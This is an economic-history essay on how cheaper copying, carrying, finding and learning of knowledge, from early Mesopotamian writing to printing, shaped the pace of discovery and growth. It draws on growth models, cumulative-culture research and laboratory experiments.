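# Historical effects of cheaper knowledge transmission on the pace of human progress

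## What does it mean for knowledge to become cheaper to pass on?

Knowledge does little for an economy while only one person holds it. Writing, printing, libraries, the post, the telegraph and the internet each made knowledge cheaper to pass on, but economists and historians still disagree about how much this did for invention and living standards. Some of the disagreement is about evidence, and some comes from treating the cost of passing on knowledge as a single quantity, when it is several costs that fell at different times and by very different amounts.

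One craft manual illustrates the different parts of passing on knowledge. In the 1580s an anonymous craftsman, probably living in Toulouse, wrote 170 folios of instructions for casting metal, making pigments and preparing medicines, and filled the margins with comments on his own trials. According to the Making and Knowing Project's *The Manuscript*, the volume entered the French royal library in 1662 and is now in the Bibliothèque nationale in Paris. Printers issued many editions of similar collections, known as books of secrets, between the 1490s and 1800, but this one exists in a single handwritten copy. In 2020 the Project, a group of historians at Columbia University, published a free edition online.

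The transmission cost of the manual is everything it takes for someone else to be able to use the craftsman's knowledge: copying the manual, carrying it, finding it and learning from it.

A scribe who copies such a book must write out every page and redraw every sketch, and the hundredth copy takes as long as the first. A printer sets the type once. Dittmar (2011), in *Information Technology and Economic Change*, estimates that book prices fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500. Books were still expensive to carry, because they were heavy and damp ruined them. Dittmar cites contracts from the late 1500s in which a journey of about 360 kilometres added a fifth to a book's price. Dittmar also cites a shipment of 21 books from Lyon to Medina del Campo in Spain, for which carriage and insurance cost as much as thirty days of a skilled craftsman's wages. When readers in Strasbourg wanted a work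 that had come out in Wittenberg, a Strasbourg printer would usually reprint it, which made more sense than hauling copies 500 kilometres. The post and the telegraph later made carrying cheaper but did little for copying, and only the internet brought the cost of both close to zero.

It is easy to overlook that people have to find knowledge before they can use it. The Toulouse manuscript has no clear title, and its seventeenth-century binding is labelled only *Choses diverses*, "various things", so a metal founder looking for advice on moulds could not have known from the binding that it contained any. Printed books could also be hard to find, because buyers outside the printing towns depended on what travelling traders happened to carry. In *When knowledge was spread around so was prosperity*, Postrel reports the economic historian Joel Mokyr's view that Diderot's *Encyclopédie*, handbooks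 and periodicals served as "search engines" in the eighteenth century. Readers can now search the whole Toulouse manuscript electronically in the Making and Knowing Project's edition, which has an English translation beside the French.

The remaining part of passing on knowledge is learning it. In *Schooling the Eye and Hand*, Taape, Smith and Uchacz describe a laboratory course in which graduate students tried to follow the manuscript's instructions. The craftsman advises wetting moulding sand until it "gives a good hold, nevertheless coming apart easily", but gives no quantities. The students had to squeeze a handful and judge whether it kept its shape and still crumbled under a finger. Grinding brick finely enough for plaster moulds took far longer than most of them had imagined. These were beginners with one semester and often no time for a second attempt, so the course cannot show how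 much time and effort learning took a working founder in the 1580s. It does show that the written instructions omit some of what the students had to learn by doing, and even a perfect copy, delivered free and instantly, would omit it too.

### Access cost

*The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (Mokyr 2005) defines access cost as the marginal cost to a person of acquiring knowledge that someone else in society already has. Mokyr divides this cost differently from the four parts above, into establishing that the knowledge exists, finding the cheapest supplier, obtaining it, and verifying it. The price of a book does not reflect the last part, because a cheap recipe may still be wrong. Mokyr gives most of the credit for falling access costs before the Industrial Revolution to "open science", the custom of publishing methods and results so that others could test them, which was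 more a social change than a technological one.

The cost that matters is the marginal one, meaning the cost of acquiring knowledge by the cheapest route. *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Mokyr, 1999) gives the example of Schrödinger's wave equations, which are very hard for an average person to master but easy for an advanced student of quantum mechanics. Anyone else who needs the equations will go to such a student. Access can therefore improve a great deal without most of the population noticing. Mokyr estimates that the people who carried technical progress in industrialising Europe numbered in the thousands, perhaps a few tens of thousands. The historian Liliane Hilaire-Pérez objected that this group was too small. In *Knowledge, Enlightenment, and the Industrial Revolution* (2006), Mokyr conceded that there was a good case for including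 more artisans, but still held that mass education had not driven events.

People can also deliberately keep knowledge hard to access. The technique of casting movable type was close to a trade secret for nearly a century after Gutenberg; the earliest published account that Dittmar knows of dates from 1540.

### What can go on paper, and what spreads

The moulding sand illustrates the distinction between codified and tacit knowledge, which runs through the whole literature. Codified knowledge is what an author can write down and a reader can use without meeting the author. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice, or by working beside someone who has it, and find hard to put into words. According to Mokyr, books and articles carried codified knowledge in eighteenth-century Europe, travelling artisans and industrial spies carried tacit knowledge, and exhibitions, museums and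 letters carried a little of both. Tacit knowledge is also more fragile, because it is lost when its holder dies without training a successor.

The border between tacit and codified knowledge moves. Better technical drawings, standard measures and common notation allowed engineers to put on paper what they had earlier known only from practice, and Bernard de Bélidor's *Architecture hydraulique* of 1737 did this for much of civil engineering. Some knowledge stays tacit only because nobody has written it down. *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (Cowan, David and Foray, 2000) is a sceptical guide to how economists use both terms, and its caution is reasonable, since a skill that is tacit at one date may be codified later. But at any given date, tacit knowledge limits what cheaper copies can pass on. Mokyr argues that printing was not decisive by itself, because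 otherwise the Industrial Revolution might have come in the sixteenth century. This is a good argument that printing was not a sufficient cause, but it leaves open whether printing was a necessary one.

Invention is also different from diffusion. Mokyr treats everything a society knows as a set, held in people's minds and in storage devices such as books. A discovery adds to the set, while diffusion spreads what is already in it. If a second workshop learns the Toulouse method of casting a lizard from life, the method has diffused, which may make that workshop richer without adding to what the world knows. Someone who works out a better binder for the sand has invented something. Evidence that a technology helped existing methods spread therefore doesn't by itself show that it made new ones arrive faster.

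A similar ambiguity affects economic growth. A level effect is a one-time gain, after which growth returns to its earlier rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the rate itself. Lucas, in *On the mechanics of economic development*, imagines a country that removes an inefficiency which had been costing it five per cent of output, an enormous amount. If the gain arrives over ten years, it adds about half a percentage point to growth in each of them, and then it is over. Suppose that income per person starts at 100 and would otherwise grow at 1.5 per cent a year, roughly the rate that the Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) gives for Britain and Sweden over the past two centuries:

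| | After 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change: 1.5% a year | 116 | 443 |
| Level effect: 2% for ten years, then 1.5% | 122 | 466 |
| Growth effect: 2% permanently | 122 | 724 |

The two cases produce identical growth figures for the first decade, and it can take much longer to tell them apart. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, calculates that growth in the United States has run well above its long-run rate for more than fifty years because of rising education and other changes that cannot continue indefinitely. The kind of effect cheaper transmission has depends on how far new discoveries build on old ones, a relation that economists express in an equation called the idea production function.

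### Measuring the pace of progress

Researchers cannot observe the pace of progress directly, so they use substitute measures. Much of the dispute over printing arises because they chose different ones.

Output per worker, or income per person where the records allow nothing better, is the measure closest to what people care about. But national averages hide gains that stay within a small trade or take generations to spread. The Nobel Prize paper shows that income per person in England and Sweden barely rose between 1300 and 1700, although those centuries include the printing press and Newton's laws of motion. Dittmar notes that economists have found no effect of the printing press in measures of aggregate productivity, and that until the mid-1990s they had found none of the computer either.

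Dittmar measures prosperity by counting people in cities. More people died in early modern towns than were born there, so towns grew only by attracting migrants. These migrants came largely for wages and opportunities, so a growing town was usually prosperous, though political capitals are an exception. A town may also grow at its neighbours' expense, in which case the region has gained less than the town's figures suggest.

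Researchers usually measure invention by counting patents, but many inventions are never patented. Moser (2012), in *Innovation without Patents*, found that 89 per cent of the British exhibits at the world's fair of 1851 had no patent. Clancy, in *Can we learn about innovation from patent data?*, reviews modern studies of prize competitions, most of which could match only 10 to 30 per cent of inventions to a patent. Those figures are probably underestimates, but Clancy is fairly confident that the true share is below half. Patent counts also change for reasons unrelated to invention. Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, traced the decline in American patents during the 1970s to tight budgets at the Patent Office, though he still regarded patents as a unique resource.

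Book titles show what printers thought they could sell. Mokyr cites a study of French private libraries, probably unrepresentative, in which about 3 per cent of the books dealt with useful knowledge and more than half were novels. Adoption dates, such as the year of a city's first printed book, are often precise, but they show when the technology spread, not how people used it. Jara-Figueroa, Yu and Hidalgo (2017), in *How the medium shapes the message*, count births of people who later became famous as scientists or artists, using biographies in Wikipedia and printed encyclopedias. They warn that such sources reflect the people who compile them. A deeper problem, which is also the paper's subject, is that printing may have produced more scientists or may have left better records of the scientists there were.

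### Separating cause from coincidence

Even with a good measure, a town that prospered after acquiring a press is weak evidence that the press caused the prosperity, because printers may have picked towns that were about to prosper anyway. Researchers have three main ways to address this problem.

The simplest method is to compare how places changed after they got the technology with how similar places without it changed over the same period. Suppose that towns with a press grew by 10 per cent in the century before printing and by 30 per cent in the century after, while comparable towns without one grew by 10 and then 20 per cent. The second group suggests that half of the rise would have happened anyway, which leaves ten percentage points for the press. This estimate is reliable only if the towns really are comparable. If printers chose towns for some promise that does not appear in the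 records, growth that came from that promise will be wrongly attributed to the press.

An instrumental variable is a factor that changes who gets a technology but affects the outcome in no other way. Dittmar uses distance from Mainz, where Gutenberg established the first press around 1450. Only a few men there knew the technique, and as they and their successors moved outwards, nearer towns tended to get presses earlier. Dittmar first predicts from distance how likely each town was to have an early press, then tests whether towns with a higher predicted chance grew faster. Because the prediction uses only distance, it is not affected by printers choosing towns that already looked promising.

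These estimates are valid only if distance from Mainz affected towns through printing and in no other way, which no statistical test can fully establish. Dittmar offers some support by showing that distance from Mainz was not correlated with city growth before printing spread. Jara-Figueroa and colleagues, who use the same instrument to study famous births, simply assert the condition, though they mention that others have used distance from Mainz to study the spread of Protestantism. If the presses brought the Reformation, and the Reformation itself then changed towns, the estimate includes the Reformation's effects and does not isolate the effect of cheaper books on useful knowledge.

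In a natural experiment, a historical accident or a policy gives some people access to knowledge and withholds it from others like them. Donges and Selgert (2021) study territories that Prussia annexed, which brought them under a patent law with stricter tests of novelty. Patents there dropped sharply, leaving knowledge that firms might have patented free for others to use, and the territories sent more exhibits to world's fairs. A historian who had only the patent counts would have concluded that invention had collapsed. Because annexation changes more than patent law, the researcher has to show that other aspects of Prussian rule do not explain the result.

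An artificial neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, a long list of numbers that training adjusts. Copying the file that holds them creates a second system with the same skills, including skills that nobody has managed to write down. By contrast, the reader of the Toulouse manuscript could buy a copy of the text but could not acquire the craftsman's skill that way.

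## Why would cheaper transmission speed up discovery, and by how much?

Researchers make discoveries partly by using what other people have already found out, so they should make more of them when existing knowledge becomes cheaper to get. How many more depends on how far new ideas build on old ones. Economists express that relation in the idea production function:

dA/dt = δ × R^λ × A^φ

A is the stock of ideas. Nobody can count ideas, so economists usually infer A from productivity. If A rises by 1 per cent, the same workers and machines produce about 1 per cent more. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is the rate at which researchers add to the stock. R is the amount of research effort, and δ is a constant that sets how many ideas a unit of effort yields.

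The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers find twice as many ideas. If it is lower, they find fewer than that, because some of them are chasing the same result. The exponent φ measures how past discoveries affect new ones. It is positive if existing ideas make researchers more productive, as calculus did for physicists, and negative if new ideas get harder to find because earlier researchers took the easy ones.

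Transmission cost affects R, because time researchers spend learning old results is time they can't spend looking for new ones. It also affects how much of A they can use. For example, a metal founder gained nothing from the Toulouse manuscript while it sat unread in the royal library.

The usable share of A is hard to put into the equation because φ combines two opposite effects. Past ideas help only the researchers who can reach them, but once someone has made an easy discovery, nobody else can add it to the stock. If the helpful effect alone had an exponent of 0.5, researchers whose access grew from a quarter of the stock to all of it would make discoveries twice as fast. But the 0.5 is a guess, because we can estimate only the net value of φ from records of growth and research effort. We therefore can't use those records to determine how much wider access speeds up discovery. The value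 of saved learning time is easier to calculate.

### A worked example

If λ = 1 and φ = −2, values close to an estimate for the whole American economy, each 1 per cent increase in A cuts the growth rate that a given number of researchers can achieve by about 3 per cent. If A has been growing steadily at 1 per cent a year, research effort must therefore grow by 3 per cent a year to maintain that rate.

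Now let the time that researchers spend learning fall overnight from 50 per cent of their working hours to 10 per cent, a deliberately extreme change. The share left for research rises from 50 to 90 per cent, so effective research is 1.8 times what it was, and growth jumps from 1 to 1.8 per cent. But researchers now work through the easier discoveries sooner, and growth slides back:

| Years after the change | Growth of A per year | A compared with no change |
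|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.80% | no difference |
| 10 | 1.49% | 6.5% higher |
| 25 | 1.27% | 12.5% higher |
| 50 | 1.11% | 17.5% higher |
| 100 | 1.02% | 20.7% higher |
| Eventually | 1.00% | 21.6% higher |

The final gain is a factor of the cube root of 1.8, or about 22 per cent. The economy reaches each level of knowledge about twenty years earlier than it otherwise would. This is a level effect, and half the extra growth disappears within about 15 years, according to a formula Jones derives for this kind of model.

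More duplication would change the timing of the gain but not its final size. If λ were 0.5, the same historical data would imply a φ of about −0.5. Growth would then jump only to 1.34 per cent, but it would fall back more slowly, and the final gain would still be 22 per cent.

How long the boost to growth lasts depends heavily on the underlying growth rate. Suppose A had been growing at 0.1 per cent a year, as it might have been in a preindustrial economy, and φ was also −2, though nobody knows its value then. The same fall in learning time would raise growth to only 0.18 per cent, and half of that increase would take almost 150 years to disappear. A historian of printing could easily miss an effect of that size, or mistake it for a permanent one.

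The result is very different if φ = 1, as in the economist Paul Romer's 1990 growth model. Past ideas then help so much that a constant number of researchers can keep A growing at a constant rate forever. Cutting learning time from 50 to 10 per cent would permanently raise growth from 1 to 1.8 per cent, and after a century A would be 2.2 times what it would otherwise have been. So in this framework, cheaper transmission has a level effect if φ is below 1 and a growth effect otherwise.

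Cheaper access may also bring in people who could not have done research before. If the number of researchers doubles while learning time falls, effective research rises to 3.6 times its earlier level and the final gain is 53 per cent. This is still a level effect, because a society cannot keep raising the share of its people who do research. Growth would rise permanently only if research effort kept growing at a faster rate. With φ = −2, raising the growth of research effort from 3 to 4 per cent a year would raise the growth it supports from 1 to 1.33 per cent.

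In practice, that limit may be far off. Jones points to the many talented people in China and India, and women everywhere, who never had the chance to become researchers. Level effects can also dominate growth for generations. American income per person has grown by 2 per cent a year since 1950, and Jones roughly estimates that just 0.3 percentage points of that came from population growth, the only lasting source of growth in the model.

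The worked example is generous in assuming that every hour saved on learning becomes an hour of equally productive research. Researchers waiting for a telescope or a clinical trial cannot use the saved hours that productively. Aghion, Jones and Jones similarly argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that, when research is automated, any part that is essential but hard to improve can hold back the whole process.

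### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The value φ = −2 rests largely on *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017), which defines research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the effective number of researchers. For the American economy, the paper calculates the effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual property by the earnings of highly educated workers. By this measure, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has fallen slightly, so research productivity has fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years.

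This is hard to reconcile with φ = 1, under which growth should have risen along with research effort. Bloom and colleagues' estimate implies a φ of −2.4, which Jones rounds to −2 in a later review. Using −2.4 instead of −2 lowers the final gain in the worked example from 22 per cent to 19 per cent.

Research productivity also fell in most of the individual fields they studied. Doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. In cancer research, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985 and just over one year in 2006, though the figure had been rising in the decade before 1985. One of their two measures for cotton shows no decline.

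A single φ hides large differences between fields. For corn, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply a φ between about −3.5 and −6, so a 1.8-fold rise in research would eventually lift yields by 9 to 14 per cent. For chips, φ is about 0.8, and the same rise would eventually make them 19 times as dense as they would have been without it. In an industry that doubled density every two years, that is only eight or nine years' progress.

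Chips are also the basis of an objection to the word "harder". Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that chip density had doubled about 25 times since the early 1970s. The latest doubling therefore added millions of times more density than the first, so it is not surprising that it took more people. The objection is fair for chips, because a φ of 0.8 means that past discoveries helped researchers make absolute improvements. It has much less force for the economy as a whole, where φ is negative and even absolute improvements have become more difficult.

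A more serious challenge is that Bloom and colleagues never observe ideas, but assume that productivity grows in step with them. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by linking American patents to census records of all private firms with employees. Between 1977 and 2017, patents per dollar of research spending rose. Among publicly listed companies, which earlier researchers had mostly used, total patents per dollar fell, but frequently cited and "breakthrough" patents per dollar rose. When a firm increased its research spending by 1 per cent, its patents rose by about 0.26 per cent at the start of the period and 0.48 per cent at the end.

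Fort and colleagues also find that sales per worker grew faster at firms whose patents grew faster, and that this link did not weaken. The growth that firms achieved for other reasons declined. One possible explanation they mention is that firms now benefit less from other firms' ideas, which would be a failure of transmission.

Moser's and Clancy's figures on unpatented inventions show that patents are a poor proxy for ideas, so Fort and colleagues have not shown that ideas in general are as easy to find as ever. But their results are a good reason to read φ = −2 as a measure of how hard it has become to get growth out of research, whatever the cause. If ideas are not getting harder to find, cheaper transmission could speed up discovery, though not necessarily income growth, for much longer than the worked example suggests.

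### Ideas from other ideas, and from other people

The idea production function treats knowledge as a single quantity and leaves out how people turn old ideas into new ones. *Recombinant Growth* (1998), by the economist Martin Weitzman, proposes that they combine old ideas. For example, medieval shipbuilders probably borrowed the door hinge to hang rudders (Mesoudi, Laland and colleagues, *The Cultural Evolution of Technology and Science*, 2013).

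Bringing separate stocks of knowledge together increases the number of ideas that can be combined. Two towns that each know 100 techniques, with none in common, can try 4,950 pairs apiece, or 9,900 between them. If each learns the other's techniques, there are 19,900 possible pairs. The extra 10,000 each combine a technique from one town with one from the other, so nobody could have tried them before.

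Most pairs are worthless, however, and someone has to test them. Weitzman concluded that the number of possible combinations eventually exceeds any society's capacity to develop them, so growth depends on the resources people put into development. On this view, cheaper transmission matters most when a society is short of combinations to try, and adds little once it has more than it can test.

In *Knowledge Growth and the Allocation of Time* (2014), Robert Lucas and Benjamin Moll model growth as the result of people learning from those they meet. People divide their time between producing goods and looking for others to learn from, and they adopt the methods of anyone they meet who is more productive. Because nobody is paid for what others learn from them, people spend less time searching than would be best for society. If meetings become more frequent, growth rises permanently.

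This is a growth effect, but growth continues forever only under the strong assumption that someone always has a better method to copy. Nobody in the basic model invents anything, so if there were a best existing method, everyone would eventually learn it and growth would stop. The model therefore describes diffusion better than discovery. It explains why a society with a lot of unshared knowledge could grow quickly for a long time when communication improved.

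### Copying errors and the size of the population

Anthropologists and biologists have approached the question by studying cumulative culture, the build-up over generations of techniques that no one could have invented alone. They are as concerned with how knowledge is lost as with how it is found.

Joseph Henrich's model of 2004 is the usual starting point. Mesoudi (2011), in *Variable Cultural Acquisition Costs Constrain Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, restates it as follows. Each member of a new generation tries to copy the most skilled member of the last one. Most fall short, but results vary, and occasionally someone does better than the master. In a larger population it is more likely that at least one person will. If a is the typical shortfall, b the spread of results and N the number of people, average skill changes in each generation by

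−a + b × (0.577 + ln N)

where ln N is the natural logarithm of N. Skill accumulates when the total is positive and decays when it is negative. If the shortfall is five times the spread, a population needs about 83 people to keep its skills from decaying. If better teaching reduces the shortfall to four times the spread, 31 are enough. Accurate transmission can thus make up for a small population, and a large population for poor transmission. The archaeological evidence that population size matters is mixed, since several researchers have found that it does not predict how complex a people's tools were.

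Copying errors do so much damage because they compound. Suppose that each generation has an 85 per cent probability of learning each technique from the last, and that a lost technique stays lost. After ten generations, only 20 per cent of the techniques survive. If the probability is 99 per cent, 90 per cent survive. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, used a model to compare the effect of copying accuracy with the effects of inventing, modifying and combining techniques. Accuracy mattered most, combination and modification mattered less, and the rate of wholly new invention hardly mattered.

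In the simulations of *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already relied on learning from one another began to accumulate culture under a wide range of conditions only when copying was more than 85 per cent accurate. Populations that started out mostly learning alone needed accuracy close to 100 per cent, but the modellers had deliberately weighted the simulation against social learning. The exact thresholds come from a model of how large brains evolved, so they should not be applied to scribes or printers.

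Laboratory experiments support the general point. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews studies in which chains of participants passed on designs for paper aeroplanes, hand-axes and baskets. Improvements were more likely to build up when participants could teach or talk to one another. In these models and experiments, accurate transmission helps mainly by preventing loss, which gives inventors more to build on but does not make any of them invent faster.

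### The burden of knowledge

Someone has to learn everything a society keeps, so Mesoudi changed Henrich's model to make the shortfall grow with the amount of skill there is to copy. Accumulation then stops at a ceiling. In the simplest version, the shortfall is proportional to existing skill. Making learning easy enough to halve that proportion doubles the ceiling, whereas doubling the population from 1,000 to 2,000 raises it by only 9 per cent. Easier learning therefore matters a lot in this model, but it again has only a level effect.

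Mesoudi's main example is mathematics. British pupils learn algebra between the ages of 11 and 14 and calculus, a seventeenth-century invention, between 16 and 18. Master's students learn measure theory, which dates from about 1900, at 22 or later. Students can skip some of a subject's history. They learn to count in tens without first mastering the Babylonians' base-60 numerals, for example, and a better textbook can shorten their studies further. If every student had to retrace the whole history, there would eventually be no time left to add to the subject.

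The evidence that learning is taking longer comes from the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of the growth calculations), who calls the problem the burden of knowledge. Mesoudi reports Benjamin Jones's analysis of 294 Nobel laureates and notable inventors, which found that the age at which people were most likely to make a major contribution rose from about 32 in 1900 to about 38 in 2000. The age rose because careers started later, not because people lived longer, since the decline in output after 40 looked the same at both dates. Laureates were also four years older when they received their doctorates. Universities may have lengthened training for other reasons, so the six-year rise is not a pure measure of how much more there was to learn, but a growing burden would produce this pattern.

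Benjamin Jones also found that research teams had grown. Each member of a team can learn a smaller part of the subject, but members must use some of the effort this saves to pass knowledge to one another.

In the worked example, learning time fell to 10 per cent and stayed there. If the burden of knowledge is real, learning time will gradually rise again as A grows, and some of the 22 per cent gain will be lost unless learning keeps getting quicker. Cheaper copying alone does not prevent this and may make it worse, because it preserves more for the next generation to learn without making any of it quicker to learn.

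### When more sharing slows discovery

People who can see what everyone else is doing tend to copy whoever is ahead. This makes sense for each person but can leave the group with only one line of work. Derex and Boyd (2016), in *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, tested this by having 144 students at the University of Montpellier play a computer game in groups of six.

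The players had to develop a remedy for a virtual virus by combining ingredients three at a time. They began with six ingredients, which allow 56 combinations. Two of these combinations each produced a new ingredient, which opened up better combinations and then further ingredients. This created two separate paths, A and B, each with three stages. To get beyond the third stage, a group needed the last ingredient from each path.

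In 12 of the groups, every player saw the results of all five others after each of 72 rounds. In the other 12, the six players worked as three pairs and for the first 36 rounds saw only their partner's results. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three rounds before returning to their own.

| Share of groups that completed | Everyone connected | Partly connected |
|---|---|---|
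| Path A | 50% | 91.7% |
| Path B | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Both paths | 0% | 58.3% |

Seven of the partly connected groups completed both paths, and all seven went on to combine them. There were only twelve groups of each kind, but chance alone would produce a difference between none and seven less than once in a hundred times. The fully connected groups were ahead early on, but they stopped improving their remedies after 35 rounds on average, because a player who tried the other path had to accept worse scores at first.

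Derex and Boyd built their game so that progress required combining two paths, which affects how widely their result applies. In an earlier experiment by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, better-connected groups did better on a difficult search problem, but players could jump from any solution to any other, so a group that had settled on a poor one could still escape. Copying was also effortless in Derex and Boyd's game. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups lose skills, and Derex and Boyd expect the best arrangement to lie between isolation and full connection. Derex, Perreault and Boyd reached the same conclusion with a model in *Divide and conquer* (2018).

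The isolated pairs preserved variety, but they needed the visits to use it, and three groups failed because all their pairs had happened to take the same path. The experiment therefore does not show that isolation is good for discovery either. In this experiment, cheaper transmission does harm only when it leads everyone to abandon the alternatives before anyone has developed them.

*Emergence of innovations in networked populations with reputation-driven interactions* (Gallarta-Sáenz, Pérez-Martínez and Gómez-Gardeñes, 2024) reports a similar result from a simulation. Pairs of simulated people meet and combine what they know, using rules adapted from Derex and Boyd's work. Discovery speeds up when people mildly prefer to meet the most knowledgeable. When the preference is too strong, a few experts end up with most of the knowledge, variety shrinks and discovery slows.

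What people already understand also affects how much they gain from sharing. Yaman, Tian and Lindström (2025), in *Semantic knowledge guides innovation and drives cultural evolution*, had 1,243 participants combine items to make new ones, such as a stone and a branch to make an axe. Some saw pictures of the objects, while others played by the same rules but saw abstract symbols, so they could not use what they knew about stones and branches. Participants worked either alone or in groups of six, whose members could look at one another's successes.

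With pictures, groups discovered a wider range of items, and the advantage was greater in groups that copied more. With symbols, groups discovered no more than computer players choosing at random. Copying still raised individual scores in those groups, because people could repeat a successful recipe without understanding it. This is diffusion in the terms of the growth debate, and it did not widen the range of items the group discovered.

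The recipes in this experiment followed common sense, so background knowledge was bound to help. In a field where common sense misleads, such knowledge might hinder discovery. Still, the result points to a condition missing from the idea production function. In that function, a larger reachable stock of ideas automatically helps researchers, but these participants made new discoveries from what they copied only when they knew enough to guess what to try next.

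## Did writing speed up innovation?

The oldest surviving texts are mostly accounts. Around 3300 BCE, officials at Uruk in southern Mesopotamia began to write on clay tablets, mainly to keep track of grain, animals and workers. In *Writing and the State*, Benati, Carugati and Leon-Ablan estimate that there are 3,000 to 5,000 early texts and that the great majority are administrative. Many of the rest are lists of words.

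Writing grew out of simpler bookkeeping. Officials had long used clay tokens to stand for quantities of goods. They later sealed tokens inside clay balls, pressed tokens into the outside of some balls, and finally made the same marks on flat tablets. These tablets, which archaeologists class as proto-writing, could each record a quantity and a type of goods. True writing could also list people and combine many transactions in one document.

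Writing later gained other uses. According to the anthropologist Jack Goody, as summarised in Kohler, Bird and Wolpert's *Social Scale and Collective Computation*, merchants used documents to give credit, landowners used them to register title, and rulers issued law codes such as Hammurabi's. People also sent letters. Thucydides says that an Athenian commander in Sicily put his report in writing so that messengers could not garble it. Mesopotamian scribes eventually wrote about medicine and prediction, and Maya rulers had their achievements and ancestry carved in stone. Passing on inventions does not seem to have been a main reason any of these places adopted writing.

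For its first thousand years or more, writing made knowledge easier to store but did little to make it easier for most people to access. In early Mesopotamia hardly anyone outside the palace could read, and only scribes with years of training could write. Merchants began to keep private archives after 2000 BCE. The earliest scripts used signs for whole words or ideas and took a long time to learn. The scripts that followed were each easier to learn than the last. Syllabic scripts for Semitic languages appeared in the late third millennium BCE, followed by alphabets of consonants and then by the Greek alphabet, which also had vowels.

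### Size first, then records

*Scale and information-processing thresholds in Holocene social evolution* (Shin, Price and colleagues, 2020) is the broadest statistical study of writing's place in social development. It uses Seshat, a databank in which researchers code what historians and archaeologists know about past societies, century by century where the evidence allows. The sample has 414 observations of 285 polities (political units of any size, from villages to empires) in 30 regions, dating from the Neolithic to just before each region industrialised.

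An earlier team had condensed 51 variables into nine scores. Four mainly measure scale: population, territory, the capital's population and the number of levels of hierarchy. The other five cover government, infrastructure, writing, types of text and money.

Shin and colleagues analysed the nine scores using principal component analysis, which replaces many correlated measures with a few weighted sums. The first principal component, the sum that captures the most variation, accounts for 77 per cent of it. It gives all nine scores similar weights, from 0.80 to 0.93, so it is in effect an overall complexity score.

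The second principal component is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much of the remaining variation as possible, though this is only 6 per cent of the total. Writing (0.31), money (0.28) and texts (0.24) have the largest positive weights, while territory (−0.35), the capital's population (−0.27), total population (−0.25) and hierarchy (−0.15) have negative ones. A polity's score on this component, which can be called its records-to-size score, is therefore high if its records and money are advanced for its size.

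The two scores are uncorrelated over the whole sample, but that hides a pattern. When Shin and colleagues averaged the records-to-size score among polities of similar complexity, it fell, rose and fell again:

| Complexity score | Records-to-size score | What grows relatively faster |
|---|---|---|
| Below −2.5 | Falls | Scale |
| −2.5 to −0.5 | Rises | Writing, texts and money |
| Above −0.5 | Falls | Scale |

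They call the turning point at −2.5 the Scale Threshold and the one at −0.5 the Information Threshold. On their interpretation, a growing polity reaches a size at which poor records hold it back, and can expand again once it has better ones. Japan's Kansai region was close to the Information Threshold in about 400 CE. Over the next two centuries its rulers greatly enlarged their territory, and by 600 the region had a national treasury, a formal law code, and a script and fiscal policies modelled on China's.

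The paper warns that the two clusters in its complexity scores appear to be an artefact of regions entering the databank at different dates and stages of development, rather than evidence of two stable types of society. Large polities also look increasingly alike, perhaps only because they have reached the top of coding scales designed for pre-modern societies. The paper also cautions that its main results rely on inspecting graphs and that the databank is still small. When a referee asked whether the cycle might continue through the Industrial Revolution, the researchers declined to speculate beyond the period their data cover, according to the review file published by Nature Communications.

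Two of them, Kohler and Wolpert, later wrote with Bird that the thresholds model is "tentative" and treated it as a way to raise questions, not as established fact. They point out that the different starting dates strongly affect the data for the smallest polities, which makes the initial phase of growth in scale the least secure part of the sequence. The thresholds are also very loose. Example polities near the Scale Threshold had a median population of about 23,000 and a mean of 48,000, while those near the Information Threshold had a median of 87,000 and a mean of 300,000.

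The most direct test of whether poor records limit growth would be to check whether polities grow more slowly just before they improve their records and faster just afterwards. Kohler and colleagues know of no such analysis. The regional studies they introduce fit the model only loosely. For example, among 30 pre-modern cases in Mesoamerica, larger polities had only slightly more elaborate writing.

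### Did writing build states?

Even a reliable sequence of events would not show that writing caused anything. Benati and colleagues try to get closer to causation by following 32 polities in Mesopotamia and western Iran from 3500 to 2900 BCE, before and after the invention of writing at Uruk. They compare each polity with itself over time and control for changes that affected all of them.

Polities that adopted true writing built more and larger government buildings. They were also more likely to have a bureaucracy with several levels, although this is inferred indirectly from seals that show scenes of authority or administration and from images of a figure archaeologists interpret as a priest-king. True writing had no detectable effect on fortifications or metal weapons, which were used to measure coercive capacity. These were associated with proto-writing instead. Allowing fifty years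 for writing to take effect made little difference to the results.

Local elites chose whether to adopt writing. An elite that was already building a strong administration had more use for it, so the administration may have led to the tablets rather than resulted from them. Benati and colleagues acknowledge that the archaeological evidence cannot cleanly identify the cause.

Neither a polity's size nor its distance from Uruk was a good predictor of whether it adopted writing, but rule by religious elites was. The study's explanation is that northern leaders could rely on obligations between kin, whereas southern temples organised large numbers of unrelated people and needed formal records of what each owed. Once the analysis controls for religious rule and other likely reasons for adoption, the effects of writing disappear on every measure except the seals showing authority or administration.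 Temple rule may have led to writing, which then strengthened the state, or temples may have produced the tablets and the large buildings independently of each other. The study is good evidence that writing and administration developed together, but weak evidence that writing was the cause.

In *State formation across cultures and the role of grain*, Opie and Atkinson (2025) placed data on 868 cultures on a tree of the world's languages and used the relationships between cultures to infer which traits came first. Writing was more likely to emerge in societies that already raised taxes, which is consistent with officials adopting it to keep tax records. Opie and Atkinson caution that a causal reading depends on their model's assumptions, and that small samples make several of the results less reliable.

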